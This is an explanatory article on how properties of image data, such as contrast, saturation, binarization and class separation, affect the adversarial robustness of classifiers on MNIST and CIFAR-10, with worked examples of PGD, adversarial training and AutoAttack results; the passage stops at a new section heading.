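# How the distribution of input data affects adversarial robustness

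## Adversarial perturbations, robust accuracy and three ways the data can change

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into kinds of animal. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong label. A classifier's adversarial robustness is its ability to give the right label despite such changes. Robustness depends on the model, the training method and the data. The properties of the data that affect it range from the brightness of individual pixels to the number of training examples.

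*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn et al., 2023) surveyed 77 papers on how data affects adversarial robustness. Most of them ran experiments only on image datasets, so the findings may not carry over to other kinds of input. The survey covers evasion, where an attacker alters the inputs to a trained model, but not poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the training data.

The best-known example of evasion is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern of noise to a picture that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, had labelled correctly. They changed each pixel value by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's number scale is about the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The two pictures look the same to a person. GoogLeNet's output changed from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%, according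 to the caption of a reprint in the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*.

Goodfellow and his co-authors chose the noise to increase the network's loss, a number that training reduces and that is high when the network's answer is wrong. They computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, then changed every value by the same small amount in the direction that increased it. Changing one value this way has almost no effect. But in a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average size m, n changes of size ε shift the score by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though each value still changes by only ε. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

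### Norms, budgets and datasets

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let δ be the list of changes to those values. Two measures of the size of δ are common in this literature. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, max |δᵢ|, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(Σδᵢ²). The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size the attacker may use, and it is meaningful only when the norm is specified. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. In a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, such a change can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74.

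Three datasets supply most of the numbers:

- MNIST consists of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the usual ℓ∞ budget is 0.3.
- CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, among them cats, ships and trucks, with usual budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2.
- ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million annotated photographs, of which the standard benchmark uses 1,000 categories, and the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

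Researchers pick budgets small enough that the true label should not change. The MNIST budget is much larger than the other two. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of about that size because MNIST pixels are essentially binary, ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits easily after changes of 0.25. The budget must stay below 0.5, because at 0.5 an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

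### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. For the attacked case, take a classifier h, a loss L, and inputs x with labels y from some data distribution. Then

robust error of h = E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h(x + δ), y) ].

In words, it is the expected loss when the attacker finds the worst permitted change for each input separately. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this is the probability that some change within the budget results in a wrong label. Making no change is always within the budget, so robust error cannot be lower than clean error.

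Computing the maximum exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, which introduced a public leaderboard of robust models. In practice, people therefore run attacks and measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. This is only an upper estimate of the true value, because a successful attack proves that the classifier fails on an input, but a better attack might succeed where the one tried did not.

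Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which someone has proved that no perturbation within the budget changes the correct answer. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and often far too low, especially if the model was not trained to make such proofs possible. Robust accuracy measured by attacks is an upper bound, and the two can be close. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a robust accuracy of 93.96% under attack for an MNIST model with a certified robustness of 93.32%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget, certified methods of that period gave much lower figures than attacks did.

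### PGD and adversarial training

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of both testing and training. For an ℓ∞ budget it works like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the loss.
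3. Move every value a small fixed step in that direction.
4. If any value has now left the budget, pull it back to the edge (this is the projection), and return to step 2.

The panda attack amounts to one large step of this kind. To check whether PGD was missing much worse perturbations, Mądry and his co-authors restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This is evidence about gradient-based attacks on the networks they tried, but we can infer little from it about networks whose gradients are uninformative.

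Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. The aim is to find network weights that minimise the worst-case loss defined above, a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

1. Take a batch of training images and run PGD on each, against the network as it currently stands.
2. Swap the originals for the perturbed versions and keep the labels.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.
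4. Attack the next batch afresh, because the network has changed.

Danskin's theorem justifies step 3 by showing that, under certain smoothness conditions, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Real networks violate these conditions, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately, but the loss still fell steadily in the 2017 experiments. The strength of the attack in step 1 matters a good deal. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained an MNIST network on one-step perturbations and cut its error on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%, but Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets such networks overfit to the one-step perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

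Their results also show how much robust accuracy depends on the attacker's effort. The same MNIST network had 95.6% accuracy against the one-step attack, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. These figures assume an attacker who knows the network completely. An attacker who has to craft perturbations on a separately trained copy does less damage. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under seven steps of PGD was 50.0% when the attacker had full knowledge of the network and 64.2% when the attacker used a copy.

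### What AutoAttack adds

PGD can fail without the tester noticing. The tester may choose a bad step size, and the attack usually tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when the network is very confident. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 model whose gradients had vanished almost everywhere for this reason. Dividing the network's raw scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made the attack work again. The model's robust accuracy was 79.67% under a version of PGD with automatic step sizes and the usual loss, but 40.22% under better attacks.

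Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn with no settings to tune, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

- PGD with automatic step sizes, using cross-entropy
- the same method with a loss that rescaling the scores cannot affect
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that crosses into another class
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients at all

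An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein applied the test to 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. Figures from before 2020 that rest on PGD alone may therefore be too high, particularly for defences other than adversarial training, which held up comparatively well.

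AutoAttack still gives an upper estimate of robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to design attacks against particular models on the RobustBench leaderboard, and list the lower figure when one succeeds. AutoAttack nonetheless remains the accepted common test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used AutoAttack figures for robust accuracy when comparing 186 robust models across four benchmarks.

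### Three questions about data

A data distribution assigns a probability to each pair of input and label, and it factors as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x). The input distribution, P(x), gives the probability of each input regardless of its label. The labelling rule, P(y|x), gives the probability of each label for a given input. Darkening every photograph in a collection changes only P(x), because a darkened cat is still a cat. If the labels "cat" and "dog" are instead merged into "pet", P(y|x) changes and the photographs stay the same. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, used this split to study how P(x) affects robustness when the labelling rule is fixed. With real images the separation is only approximate, because the experimenter gives each altered image the label of the original and assumes that a person would still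 agree with it.

The claim that robustness depends on data can refer to at least three different experiments:

- Training and testing on the same altered distribution. Ding and his co-authors pushed the pixel values of all CIFAR-10 images towards 0 or 1, trained new networks on the result and attacked them on test images altered in the same way; robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to as much as 79.7%.
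- Training on one distribution and testing on another. RobustBench, for example, scores networks on images with added corruptions such as noise and blur.
- Changing only the training set while the test set stays fixed. Ding and his co-authors also trained on 1,000, 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 CIFAR-10 images and then on the full set, and robust accuracy on the test images kept rising.

These changes are easy to confuse, but conclusions about one do not transfer to the others. The jump to 79.7% means that networks can learn high-contrast images more robustly. It gives no reason to expect the same networks to do well on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which come from a different distribution. A low score on corrupted images may come from the mismatch with the training data, or the corrupted images may be harder to classify, and separating the two explanations requires a second network trained on corrupted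 images. The corruption tests also involve no attacker and measure average accuracy, whereas robust accuracy concerns the worst case. The figures before and after a change measure performance on the same task only if the test set stays fixed.

### The puzzle of MNIST and CIFAR-10

A discrepancy in the 2017 results of Mądry and colleagues prompted much of this research. The last row of the table shows the results of Croce and Hein's 2020 retest.

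| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget | 0.3 | 8/255 (about 0.03) |
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy, PGD, 2017 | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust accuracy, AutoAttack, 2020 | 88.5% | 44.0% |

With ordinary training, accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 differs by four percentage points. With adversarial training, accuracy under attack differs by more than forty points, even though the perturbations allowed on CIFAR-10 were only about a tenth as large. A weak attack on one dataset cannot explain this gap, since AutoAttack lowered both figures by a point or two and left the gap about the same. These figures are now out of date. The record for CIFAR-10 at this perturbation size is 75.28%, according to Bunzel, which is still well below what MNIST networks reached in 2017 against much larger perturbations.

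In 2017, the network seemed the likely explanation for the weaker result on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues had seen very small networks collapse under adversarial training and predict one class for every image, and they expected larger networks to do better on CIFAR-10. Ding and colleagues suspected the images. But MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in many ways. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values, most of them close to black or white, while a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 spread over the whole range, and two pictures of dogs can differ far more than two sevens do. The training sets are similar in size, at 60,000 and 50,000 images, but CIFAR-10 is harder and may need more. Comparing the two datasets directly cannot separate these explanations, which requires experiments that change one property of the images and keep the task the same.

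## Changing the pixels while keeping the task

Ding and colleagues ran such experiments on both datasets. A short theoretical argument explains why clean accuracy might stay the same while robust accuracy changes.

### What an invertible map preserves

The Bayes error of a distribution is the lowest clean error that any classifier could reach on it, and a classifier that reaches it is a Bayes classifier. Applying any invertible map T to the inputs, such as turning each picture into its negative, does not change the Bayes error. A new classifier can undo T and then apply the old Bayes classifier, so it makes the same mistakes as before.

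Robust error, however, can change, because the attacker perturbs the input after T is applied. When the classifier undoes T, it also transforms the perturbation, so a change of size ε may become much larger or smaller. Taking the negative of an image preserves the size of every change, so it doesn't affect robustness. Other maps stretch some differences between images and compress others.

Ding and his co-authors illustrate this with a cube. Each input is a list of d independent numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if the first number is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The best classifier uses only the first number and makes no errors on clean data. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε succeeds only when the first number is within ε of 1/2 (the paper misprints this boundary as x₁ = 0), so the robust error is 2ε for any d. At ε = 0.1, it is 20%.

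Now choose an invertible T that carries the inputs labelled 1 to the region where the d numbers add up to more than d/2, and carries the others to the rest of the cube. Each region fills half the cube, so T can keep the data uniform, and the next step requires that it does. The Bayes error is still zero. But the attacker can now shift all d numbers by ε at once, which moves their sum by dε. With d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, and ε = 0.1, the sum moves by 78.4. Before the attack the sum averages 392, with a standard deviation of about 8.1, so almost every input is within the attacker's reach of the boundary, an instance of concentration of measure. The paper gives the bound

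robust error ≥ 1 − 1/(4dε²) = 1 − 1/31.36 ≈ 97%.

The bound comes from applying Markov's inequality to the squared distance between an input and the boundary. The proof uses 1/4 as the variance of a uniform random number between 0 and 1, but the correct value is 1/12. The result still holds because overestimating the variance only weakens the bound. With the correct variance, the bound rises to about 99%.

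The example is less like real images than it looks. The inputs are uniform on the cube both before and after T, so P(x) is unchanged and the difference in robustness comes entirely from the new labelling rule. Under that rule, an input that the attacker pushes across the diagonal boundary really belongs to the other class, whereas a perturbed image of a panda still shows a panda.

The 97% is also the robust error of the Bayes classifier, which need not be the lowest achievable. A classifier that always answers 1 is wrong on half of the diagonal task, and no perturbation changes its answer, so its robust error is only 50%. In the worked examples of *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), the most robust classifier and the Bayes classifier often have boundaries close together, but they are different objects. Limits on what any classifier can do therefore need separate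 proofs, such as those in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020). The cube shows that clean and robust error can diverge, but experiments are needed to determine whether they do so for mild changes to real pictures.

### Greyer digits and starker photographs

Ding and colleagues made the near-binary digits of MNIST more like photographs, and the photographs of CIFAR-10 more like digits.

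They smoothed the MNIST digits by averaging each pixel with its neighbours in an s × s window, then keeping the larger of the average and the original value. The strokes stay white and gain a grey fringe, which widens as s grows. They also binarized MNIST by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1.

For the photographs they used an operation they call saturation, which acts on each pixel value x separately:

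new value = 1/2 + sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2.

The level p sets the strength. Level 2 changes nothing, higher levels push values towards 0 or 1, and an infinite level rounds them. Levels below 2 pull values towards mid-grey. A light grey of 0.6 becomes 0.52 at level 1, 0.72 at level 4 and 0.91 at level 16. Despite its name, the operation is more about contrast than the vividness of colours.

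For each variant, the researchers trained one network normally and another adversarially, then tested both on images altered the same way. The attacker perturbed the altered images. On MNIST, they used LeNet5, a small convolutional network, and 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they used a 28-layer residual network and 10 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

Smoothing made the digits harder to defend. Robust accuracy was 98.1% on binarized MNIST, 95.1% on the original, 89.6% with a 5 × 5 window and 83.1% with an 8 × 8 window. With ordinary training, clean accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.3% throughout, and adversarial training reduced it by at most about a point. On CIFAR-10 the changes were much larger:

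| Saturation level | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy | Predictions that resisted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 33.6% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 43.6% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 98.4% |
| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 99.1% |
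| ∞ (two values only) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.2% |

(The paper's text gives 79.7% for level 16, but its full results list 79.4% there and 79.7% for the infinite level.)

Between levels 1 and 16, clean accuracy with ordinary training varies by about two points and robust accuracy by 46. In the last column, the attacker tries to change the network's prediction on the clean image, whether or not that prediction was right. At level 16 the attacker almost never succeeds, so nearly all the remaining robust error comes from the fifth of the images that the network gets wrong before any attack.

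Ordinary accuracy falls after level 16 because rounding is not invertible and can destroy information that separates the classes. The argument about Bayes error therefore no longer applies.

### Why two-valued images are easy to defend

Suppose every pixel is 0 or 1 and the ℓ∞ budget is below 0.5. Any permitted change leaves a pixel that started at 0 below 0.5 and a pixel that started at 1 above 0.5. A classifier that first rounds each pixel therefore recovers the original image exactly, so no perturbation within the budget can affect its answer. Its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy without adversarial training.

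Ding and his co-authors left out defences that clean up the input, such as rounding, because they wanted to study the networks themselves. In their table, the ordinary network for two-valued CIFAR-10 images has a clean accuracy of 80.3%. With a rounding step in front, its robust accuracy would also be 80.3%, slightly better than the 79.7% from adversarial training. On binarized MNIST, rounding would give 98.5%, compared with 98.1% from adversarial training.

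Rounding also works on photographs that are not fully binarized. CIFAR-10 pixel values are multiples of 1/255, so the closest are 1/510 from 0.5. Saturation at level 8 moves these pixels to 0.125 from 0.5, about four times the budget of 8/255. From level 8 upwards, an attacker therefore cannot push any pixel across 0.5, and rounding guarantees the same 80.3%. At level 4, the closest pixels are 0.0313 from 0.5, just within the budget of 0.0314, so the attacker can flip only the pixels that started at one of the two values nearest 0.5.

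Adversarial training seems to do something similar by itself. At level 8 and above, the adversarially trained networks have clean accuracies between 79.5% and 80.4%, close to the 80.3% that an ordinary network gets from black-and-white information alone. Ordinary training reaches 93.3% at level 8, so the shades of grey still carry useful information at that level. These results are consistent with the adversarially trained networks having learned to ignore the shades and rely on the pattern of light and dark, although nobody appears to have looked inside the networks to check.

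None of this protects ordinary photographs, because their attacker acts before the rounding and can push a pixel close to mid-grey across the threshold with a tiny change. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) put a rounding step in front of existing networks and attacked them. Their attack used the real rounding step for predictions and a smooth approximation for gradients. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, rounding to two values raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.4%. In the median digit, only about 47 of the 784 pixels were close enough to the threshold for the attacker to flip.

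CIFAR-10 pixels form no such clusters. When Chen and colleagues retrained an ordinary network on two-valued photographs, its clean accuracy was 80.4%, almost the same as in Ding's experiment. But accuracy fell to 46.4% when an attacker could perturb the photographs before rounding, even with a budget of only 2/255. Rounding to 16 values per colour channel instead raised clean accuracy to 94.2% but lowered accuracy under attack to 13.8%. Chen and colleagues explain that the allowed values must be far apart to stop the attacker but close together to preserve the picture, and that both are possible only if the pixels already sit in well-separated groups. For adversarially trained networks at the full budget of 8/255, the best rounding scheme of this type raised robust accuracy only from 45.5% to 47.2%.

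Ding and his co-authors found the same contrast between grey and two-valued images on Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of greyscale clothing images in the same format as MNIST. They used an edge detector to turn each image into a black-and-white line drawing, then repeated their MNIST experiments on both the original images and the drawings.

| | Fashion-MNIST | Edge images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 92.7% | 88.3% |
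| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 81.2% | 87.2% |
| Robust accuracy | 65.3% | 86.6% |

The edge images are harder to classify but much easier to defend. Ding and colleagues conclude that a harder classification task isn't enough to make a good robustness benchmark, since its pixel values can still make attacks easy to resist. The 86.6% applies to an attacker who edits the line drawing. An attacker who could perturb the photograph before the edges are extracted might be able to create or erase edges.

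Rounding can also make a classifier too insensitive. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) show a one and a four that become the same image when each pixel is rounded at 0.5, so a classifier that rounds must get one of them wrong. They then altered MNIST digits within an ℓ∞ limit to change what a person would see, and succeeded with 21% of them, according to human judges. On those digits, networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness agreed with the human label less than 5% of the time. Robust accuracy still counts their unchanged answers as correct, because it is calculated on the assumption that the true label stays the same. This assumption sometimes fails at the budgets used for MNIST, which is a reason to be careful with very high scores on near-binary images.

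### Certified error on binarized and original digits

To support their case, Ding and his co-authors trained a small network on each version of MNIST with a 2018 method by Wong and Kolter, which uses linear programming to bound how much any allowed perturbation could raise the loss. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, the certified error, meaning the share of test images without a proof of robustness, was 3.00% on binarized MNIST and 37.70% on the original. The clean error on the binarized digits was 2.35%, so the method proved robustness for nearly every image the network classified correctly.

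Rounding explains the small figure, since it makes a proof possible for every binarized digit that the network classifies correctly. The large figure mostly reflects a weak method. The same researchers' adversarially trained network had a robust error of only 4.9% on original MNIST under PGD, so the certified bound was evidently loose.

Better methods have since removed most of the difference. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retuned several kinds of certified training and reached a certified accuracy of 93.95% on original MNIST at the same budget, an error of about 6%. It also reports 93.83% for a PGD-trained network under AutoAttack, and 95.02% for one trained with a newer adversarial method. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) automatically searched the settings of the leading certified methods and found that their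 results converge on MNIST at 0.3, probably because they have reached a performance barrier.

The original digits therefore do seem harder to defend than the binarized ones, but by a few percentage points rather than the nearly 35 that the 2019 comparison suggested.

### A fixed budget on rescaled pixels

Part of the sensitivity in these experiments follows from how researchers measure perturbations. Imagine reducing the contrast of every image by multiplying each pixel's distance from mid-grey by a factor α below 1:

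new value = α(x − 0.5) + 0.5.

A network can undo the fading as easily as it can undo a negative, so clean accuracy should hardly change. But undoing the fading also divides the attacker's perturbation by α. Apart from the limits at black and white, an attack of size ε on the faded images is equivalent to an attack of size ε/α on the originals. If α is 1/2, an attack of size 8/255 is equivalent to one of size 16/255, so robust accuracy will fall even though the classes have not changed.

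Gamma correction, a standard adjustment of exposure, does something similar to different parts of an image. It raises each pixel value to a power γ, so values of γ above 1 darken the picture and values below 1 brighten it. With γ = 1.4, two dark pixels at 0.10 and 0.12 become about 0.040 and 0.051. The difference between them falls by more than 40%, while the attacker's budget stays the same. In bright areas, differences grow. Ding and colleagues trained and tested networks on CIFAR-10 with γ between 0.6 and 1.4. Clean accuracy was almost constant with ordinary training, but with adversarial training both clean and robust accuracy varied widely. They point out that the same training method could score quite differently on two collections of the same objects if these were photographed under different light or processed by different cameras.

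Unlike a change of contrast, saturation both helps and hinders the attacker. On ordinary images, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move a pixel with an original value of 0.6 to anywhere between 0.57 and 0.63. At saturation level 16, the pixel's value becomes 0.91, and the same budget covers everything that corresponds to original values between 0.55 and 0.68. This gives the attacker more control over the exact shade, but the attacker can no longer turn pixels slightly lighter than mid-gray into dark ones. Robust accuracy rises because the pattern of light and dark is enough to classify about 80% of the images. On a task that depended on fine shading, saturation might well reduce robust accuracy.

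The CIFAR-10 networks also standardise each image before processing it, by subtracting its mean pixel value and dividing by its standard deviation. Saturated images have more widely spread values, so this step shrinks the perturbation further. Using the same ε on two datasets therefore allows the same change in brightness, but that change can matter more in one dataset than in the other. An attacker who can change pixels by a fixed amount does face a harder job on more saturated images, so this doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes them less surprising than the nearly constant clean accuracy suggests.

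### Room to perturb and distance between classes

Ding and his co-authors looked for a property of the altered images that could explain the results. One candidate was the volume of perturbations available to the attacker. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so a pixel at either extreme can move in only one direction. For an image with d values, all at 0 or 1, the permitted perturbations fill a volume of ε^d, compared with (2ε)^d when every value is at least ε from both extremes. On average, full saturation shrinks this volume for CIFAR-10 by a factor of about 2^2,988.

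To test whether the lost volume mattered, the researchers let PGD go below 0 and above 1, which gives the attacker the same volume on every dataset. If lack of room had protected the saturated images, their robust accuracy should have fallen sharply. At saturation level 16 it stayed at 79.4%, and at the infinite level it fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%. The largest drop was on binarized MNIST, from 98.1% to 96.1%. This is strong evidence against the lost-volume explanation. It also fits the rounding argument, because pushing a white pixel above 1 brings it no closer to the threshold.

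Another candidate was the distance between classes, because saturation moves images apart as it moves them into the corners of the cube. The measure works like this:

1. For each image in a class, find the 10% of images from other classes that are nearest to it, and average their ℓ2 distances.
2. Within the class, keep the smallest 10% of these averages and take their mean.
3. Average the result over all classes.

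Variants with larger distances generally had higher robust accuracy. The one exception was original MNIST, which had a smaller distance than the version smoothed with a 2 × 2 window but higher robust accuracy (95.1% against 93.0%).

This correlation could arise because saturation changes several other things along with distance. The researchers therefore reduced the contrast of original and binarized MNIST, using the formula for α above, until the distance between classes matched that of a smoothed version. The table gives robust accuracy, with the smoothing window size or the value of α in brackets.

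| Distance between classes | Smoothed MNIST | Original MNIST, lower contrast | Binarized MNIST, lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% (3 × 3) | 94.6% (0.970) | 98.6% (0.821) |
| 7.01 | 90.3% (4 × 4) | 95.5% (0.955) | 98.6% (0.809) |
| 6.85 | 89.6% (5 × 5) | 94.9% (0.932) | 98.5% (0.790) |

At the same distance, robust accuracy is seven to nine points higher for binarized digits than for smoothed ones. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, since the three results for lower-contrast originals are within a point of each other. The comparison also puts the binarized digits at a slight disadvantage, because their budget at α = 0.79 is equivalent to 0.38 on full-contrast images.

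Rounding explains why, because at α = 0.79 the two pixel values are 0.105 and 0.895, and a change of 0.3 cannot move either across 0.5. The same would be true down to α = 0.6. Lowering the contrast brought the classes as close together as they are in the smoothed digits, but it left every pixel too far from the threshold for the attacker to move it across. Smoothing creates grey pixels along the edges of the strokes, and many of these are close enough to the threshold to be moved across it.

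The experiment shows that this particular average distance does not determine robustness. The measure uses ℓ2, while the attacks are limited in ℓ∞. Ding and his co-authors chose ℓ2 because the ℓ∞ distance between two digits is nearly always close to 1, since somewhere in the image one digit has ink where the other has none. A different measure of separation might predict robustness better.

### Larger networks and more training images

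The remaining possible explanations concern the learner. A classifier might be able to become as robust on greyer images as on high-contrast ones, but only with a larger network or more training examples.

Ding and colleagues varied the width of their networks, which is the number of channels in each layer. On original MNIST, robust accuracy on test images rose from 87.1% at one-eighth of the normal width to 95.2% at half width, then stopped rising. Wider networks improved only on the training images. The same limit was clearer on CIFAR-10. On the original photographs, as the width factor increased from 0.25 to 1 to 4, robust accuracy on the training set rose from 32.4% to 50.4% to 90.3%, while on the test set it rose from 35.0% to 45.5% and then fell to 43.2%. Much of the largest network's robustness on the training images did not transfer to the test images.

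On fully saturated photographs, robust test accuracy was 69.2%, 75.8% and 79.7% at the same three widths. The narrowest network on saturated images was therefore far more robust than the widest one on the originals, so network size is unlikely to explain the effect of saturation, at least within this range. On saturated images, the widest network also generalised about as well under attack as without one. Its robust accuracy was 99.9% in training and 79.7% in testing, and its clean accuracy was 99.9% and 80.0%. On the original photographs, the gap between training and testing was 14 points for clean accuracy and 47 for robust accuracy.

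A large gap of this kind suggests a shortage of data, and the experiments with smaller training sets partly support this. On MNIST, robust accuracy on test images levelled off at about 27,000 training images, even for the smoothed versions, so more training images would probably not have closed the gap between variants. On CIFAR-10, it had not levelled off with the full training set. Near-binary data may need fewer examples, as in the theoretical model with Bernoulli variables that Xiong and colleagues describe. But the two fully binarized datasets behaved differently with smaller training sets, so pixel values cannot be the only thing that determines how many images are needed. Ding and his co-authors say they found no complete explanation.

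### How far the numbers can be trusted

The attacks in these experiments used ten steps of PGD on the photographs and 40 on the digits, which is few by present standards. The paper predates AutoAttack, and no one appears to have repeated the retraining experiments with it or any other stronger attack. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) applied the same saturation operation only to test images, using networks trained on unaltered images, and found that it affected adversarially trained networks less. This tests how networks respond when training and test data differ, so it can neither confirm nor refute the result of the retraining experiments.

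Stronger attacks would probably lower the figures. The 95.1% on original MNIST is more than a percentage point above what Mao and colleagues measured with AutoAttack for a PGD-trained network, although they tested a different network. The figures for heavily saturated images are especially doubtful, because very confident networks can have gradients too small for PGD to follow.

The rounding argument makes this less of a worry for the main finding. On two-valued images, and on CIFAR-10 from level 8 upwards, it guarantees that a classifier can reach the reported robust accuracy under any attack. At the other extreme, a better attack could only reduce the 43.2% on original photographs and the 83.1% on heavily smoothed digits, so the difference between the extremes would remain. The argument doesn't cover intermediate results, such as 64.0% at level 4, so the exact shape of the curve could change.

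Network size and training method matter more for interpreting the low figures. A fairly small network achieved the 43.2% with 50,000 images and the adversarial training of 2017. The record on unaltered CIFAR-10 at the same budget is now 75.28%, only five points below the 80.3% that rounding guarantees on two-valued versions of the same photographs. Most of the gap that Ding and his co-authors measured between original and saturated images therefore cannot have been a limit set by the pixel values. Ordinary photographs needed better methods to get close to the result that a simple method achieved on saturated images.

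## How far apart, how variable and how common the classes are

Ding and colleagues could not predict robustness from the average distance between classes, partly because changing the pixels altered several properties at once. In a mathematical model, distance and spread can vary independently. The usual model has two equally common Gaussian classes, which are round clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

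The best classifier for clean inputs assigns each point to the nearer centre, so its boundary lies halfway between the centres, at distance ‖μ‖ from each. It errs when a point strays more than ‖μ‖ from its own centre towards the other one. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can push every point ε closer to the boundary, so straying by ‖μ‖ − ε is now enough. Hence

clean error = Φ(−‖μ‖/σ)

robust error = Φ(−(‖μ‖ − ε)/σ),

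where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that no classifier of any kind can have a lower robust error in this model when ε is below ‖μ‖. At larger budgets the lowest achievable robust error is 50%, which a classifier reaches by always giving the same answer.

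With ε = 2, the formulas give:

| ‖μ‖ | σ | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.13% | 15.9% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

Clean error depends only on the ratio of distance to spread, so it is the same in the first two rows. Robust error also depends on how large both are compared with the budget. Doubling ‖μ‖ and σ together has the same effect as halving the budget. Raising the contrast of an image likewise has the same effect as shrinking the budget. Two tasks with the same low clean error can therefore differ sevenfold in the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve.

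Tighter classes also help. With ‖μ‖ = 3, halving σ to 0.5 lowers the robust error to 2.3%. Xiong and colleagues found that, in the papers they surveyed, robust accuracy tended to be higher when the samples within a class were close together.

In this model the same boundary is best at every ℓ2 budget, so choosing the most robust boundary does not reduce clean accuracy. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for linear classifiers and an adversary who shifts the whole test distribution by a limited ℓ2 distance.

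An ℓ∞ attacker changes this, because shifting every coordinate by ε cancels the difference between the centres wherever that difference is small. Suppose σ = 1, one coordinate of μ is 2 and a hundred others are 0.2. The best classifier for clean inputs uses all 101 coordinates and has a clean error of 0.23%, but its robust error at ε = 0.2 is 10.2%. The most robust classifier uses only the strong coordinate, which lowers the robust error to 3.6% but raises the clean error to 2.3%.

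Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, showed that for balanced Gaussian classes and a small ℓ∞ budget ε, the loss of clean accuracy grows at most in proportion to ε². The loss also shrinks exponentially as the classes move apart. When the coordinates are independent, it is zero only if every coordinate that separates the classes does so by the same amount, which they consider unimaginable in practice.

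### When one class varies more than the other

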